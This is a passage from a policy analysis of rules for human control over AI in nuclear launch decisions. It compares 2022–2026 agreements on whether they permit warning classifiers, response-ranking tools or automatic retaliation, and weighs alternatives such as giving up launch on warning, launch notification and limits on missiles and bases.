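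Diplomacy in 2026 added little detail. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus for the third consecutive time. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) says the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises removed every commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such negotiations. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Arms Control Association reported on 1 November that nuclear-weapon states had been consulting one another.

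On 19 November, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen. In a joint statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a line from the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), which all five powers had endorsed.

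The source for that week's promise about AI is Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who described an understanding between Trump and Xi in a television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). The understanding covers all major military operations, not just nuclear ones, but it calls for humans to be "involved", which is weaker than "control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it would work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI that week, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

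### Three systems under the same rules

The table shows which of three systems each text permits. The first is a classifier that alerts warning crews when it finds a launch in satellite data. The second is a tool that ranks the president's possible responses, much like the manual mode Lowther and McGiffin proposed. The third, and most drastic, would retaliate automatically once its sensors reported an attack, if the president had switched it on beforehand.

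| Text | Launch classifier | Ranking tool | Automatic retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain, France, 2022 | Yes, with a person involved | Yes, with a person involved | No |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No, unless switching it on counts as the decision |
| US defence act, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No, unless crews still carry out the launch |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes, with oversight | Yes, with oversight | No |
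| Russia, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No, unless switching it on counts as involvement |

Every text permits the classifier and the ranking tool. Whether the texts permit automatic retaliation depends largely on whether a decision made in advance counts as human control. Lowther and McGiffin think it does, although their system would still decide whether an attack was happening. Only the 2022 paper and the UN resolution clearly rule out automatic retaliation. The 2022 paper requires a person to be involved in every critical action, and the resolution opposes systems that start the decision themselves.

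Another gap in the defence act is that the passage applies only to AI, so it might not cover a machine that followed fixed rules, as Perimeter did.

### Ninety seconds and one assessment

Two Chinese military researchers predicted that AI could cut an American nuclear decision to 90 seconds. In such a decision, a classifier might report an attack and a second program might put one response at the top of a list. The president might then hear a briefing of perhaps 150 words, give the identification code and approve that response.

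This could satisfy every text in the table, because a person controlled the decision, a person took a positive action, and officers could have overseen both programs. It would also fit the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop, which requires a person to select and authorise the targets. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) reports that governments share no definition of human control or a human in the loop. Without one, nobody could easily show that the president had broken the rule.

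But the president would have had no way to judge whether the warning was true. In the false-alarm calculation, a positive result from one classifier was far more likely to be false than true. A president who saw only the classifier's conclusion could not tell how much evidence supported it. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

Ninety seconds is plenty of time for judgement if a president has already resolved never to launch on one sensor's evidence. A stricter rule could therefore specify the evidence a president must have before launching, such as a radar report that did not pass through the same software. On Blair's timetable, the president would have to wait until at least minute 10 for that report, losing most of the time AI had saved.

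Kimball proposes firmer limits. Programs that help with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority, and governments would not use AI to select nuclear targets or revise them during a war. These limits would permit the classifier but ban automatic retaliation and any ranking tool that chose targets, which none of the existing texts bans. They would not stop a president from approving a launch based only on the classifier's output, since the connection would then run through a person.

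### What verification could detect

Satellites can count silos but cannot show what software a command post uses. Inspectors inside the post could check for a direct electronic link between a warning computer and the launch equipment, or watch an exercise to see whether a launch order stopped until a person acted. Few governments would let a rival do this, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left.

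Outside observation also has limits. American intelligence tracked the test of Perimeter's command rocket in 1984, but this did not show whether a person or a machine would decide to launch. Watching an exercise might reveal how quickly an order travels, but not whether the officer who approved it had doubts or felt free to refuse.

For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) favours limits that countries impose on themselves. Kimball objects that national policies are easy to change, and wants governments to report regularly to an international group of experts. Such reports could reveal contradictions and give each side a chance to ask questions. But they would be weak evidence about a system that a government wanted to hide.

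### Giving up launch on warning

If a country does not plan to launch before an attack lands, its president does not have to decide by minute 17. The president could wait for the radar report, then for the first explosions, and take hours or days to choose a response. Kimball wants all nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A government could do this alone, and its leaders would gain the time even if no rival believed it had done so.

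Chambers and colleagues make the main argument for keeping prompt launch, which is that it stops an attacker from counting on destroying the missiles in their silos. But even if the president waited, attacking the silos would use up most of the warheads on Russia's land-based missiles. Aiming two at each of the 400 silos would take 800 of the estimated 1,092, and the American submarines at sea would survive.

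Prompt launch might also destroy enemy missiles before they are fired, a goal American planners call "damage limitation". The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wants to give this goal less emphasis without abandoning it. That would weaken one reason to launch quickly. Colby also wants more options for using nuclear weapons in a regional war, where flight times are shortest.

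The argument for launching quickly is strongest in a very large attack, which satellites and radars should both show clearly. It is weak for an attack by a dozen gliders, which is also when radar confirmation is most likely to come too late. A president could therefore keep the option of a quick launch for a massive, confirmed attack and rule it out for anything smaller.

### Forces and communications that survive

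Waiting is safe only if enough weapons, and someone who can order their use, would survive an attack. Most of the surviving American weapons would be on submarines, so communications are the weaker point. Cimbala and Lowther expect that Russia would probably launch cyberattacks on American warning and command networks before using a nuclear weapon. They list possible protections for satellites, including larger numbers of small satellites and the ability to manoeuvre. Mobile command posts and backup radio links would protect command networks on the ground and in the air.

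These measures are expensive and take years, and a president has to trust them before they relieve any pressure. Technology could also undermine them. Shanahan warns that AI that could reliably locate submerged missile submarines would weaken confidence in retaliation. Nobody is publicly known to have such a system, but one would make the argument for waiting much weaker.

Britain and France have small submarine fleets, so losing even one vessel would matter more to them than to the United States. The remedy protects a country's ability to retaliate, which allows its leaders to wait, but it does not protect people from the attack itself.

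### Notice before launch

Notification is a much less expensive way to gain time. A message sent the day before a test gives officers far more time than any program could save after launch. Russia and the United States could extend their existing notification agreement to regional missiles, including gliders, which would require notices like the one sent before the first Oreshnik strike.

A launch notice has to reach the people watching the screens, which apparently did not happen in Russia in 1995. A shared list at the warning centre would solve much of that problem without AI. The more serious objection is that a government planning an attack would send no notice, or a false one. Officers could use a notice to explain an expected launch, but could not treat a missing one as proof of an attack.

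Notification also works poorly in wartime. A country that announced a conventional strike in advance would help the target move its forces or defend itself. Russia could warn Washington about Oreshnik because the United States was not the target. In a direct war between the two countries, neither would have much reason to keep warning the other.

### Limits on missiles and bases

A ban on gliders alone would gain little time, because a ballistic missile from Germany would reach Moscow at most about two minutes later than a glider, and could arrive sooner. If both sides kept all such missiles out of range of each other's capitals, the nearest American land-based missiles would be about 30 minutes from Moscow. Russia could reciprocate by moving its Oreshniks from Belarus to Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, but a typical flight to Berlin would still take only about 13 minutes, up from nine.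 Removing the threat to Berlin would require a much larger exclusion zone or a ban on the missiles.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was such a ban. Cimbala and Lowther argue that NATO's missile deployments in the 1980s persuaded Moscow to seek reductions, and they want the alliance to match Russia's hypersonic weapons today. On this view, giving up the missiles first would weaken NATO's bargaining position. But the 1980s deployments also fed Soviet fears of a strike on the leadership, so years of greater danger might come before any agreement.

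Submarines would still be an obstacle to gaining time, because one in the Norwegian Sea could hit Moscow in about 12 minutes. A rule keeping them farther away would be hard to verify without revealing their locations, and they depend on secrecy to survive. A ban on testing missiles on depressed trajectories would be easier to verify, since other countries can track test flights.

Kimball suggests starting with a freeze on long-range launchers. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has about 550 counting empty silos, and Britain and France together have about 96. Other countries could largely check these numbers by satellite. A freeze would help more forces survive by limiting the size of an attack, but it would not lengthen missile flight times.

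The political prospects for new arms limits are poor. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026 after Trump failed to respond to a Russian offer to keep its limits for another year, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues*. That month China refused to join three-way disarmament talks, and its foreign ministry called the US demand "neither fair, reasonable, nor realistic" (ul Khaliq, 2026, *China rejects US demand to attend trilateral nuclear disarmament talks*). A limit on bases in Europe would not need China's agreement, but it would need Germany's, because Germany and its partners are developing their own gliders.
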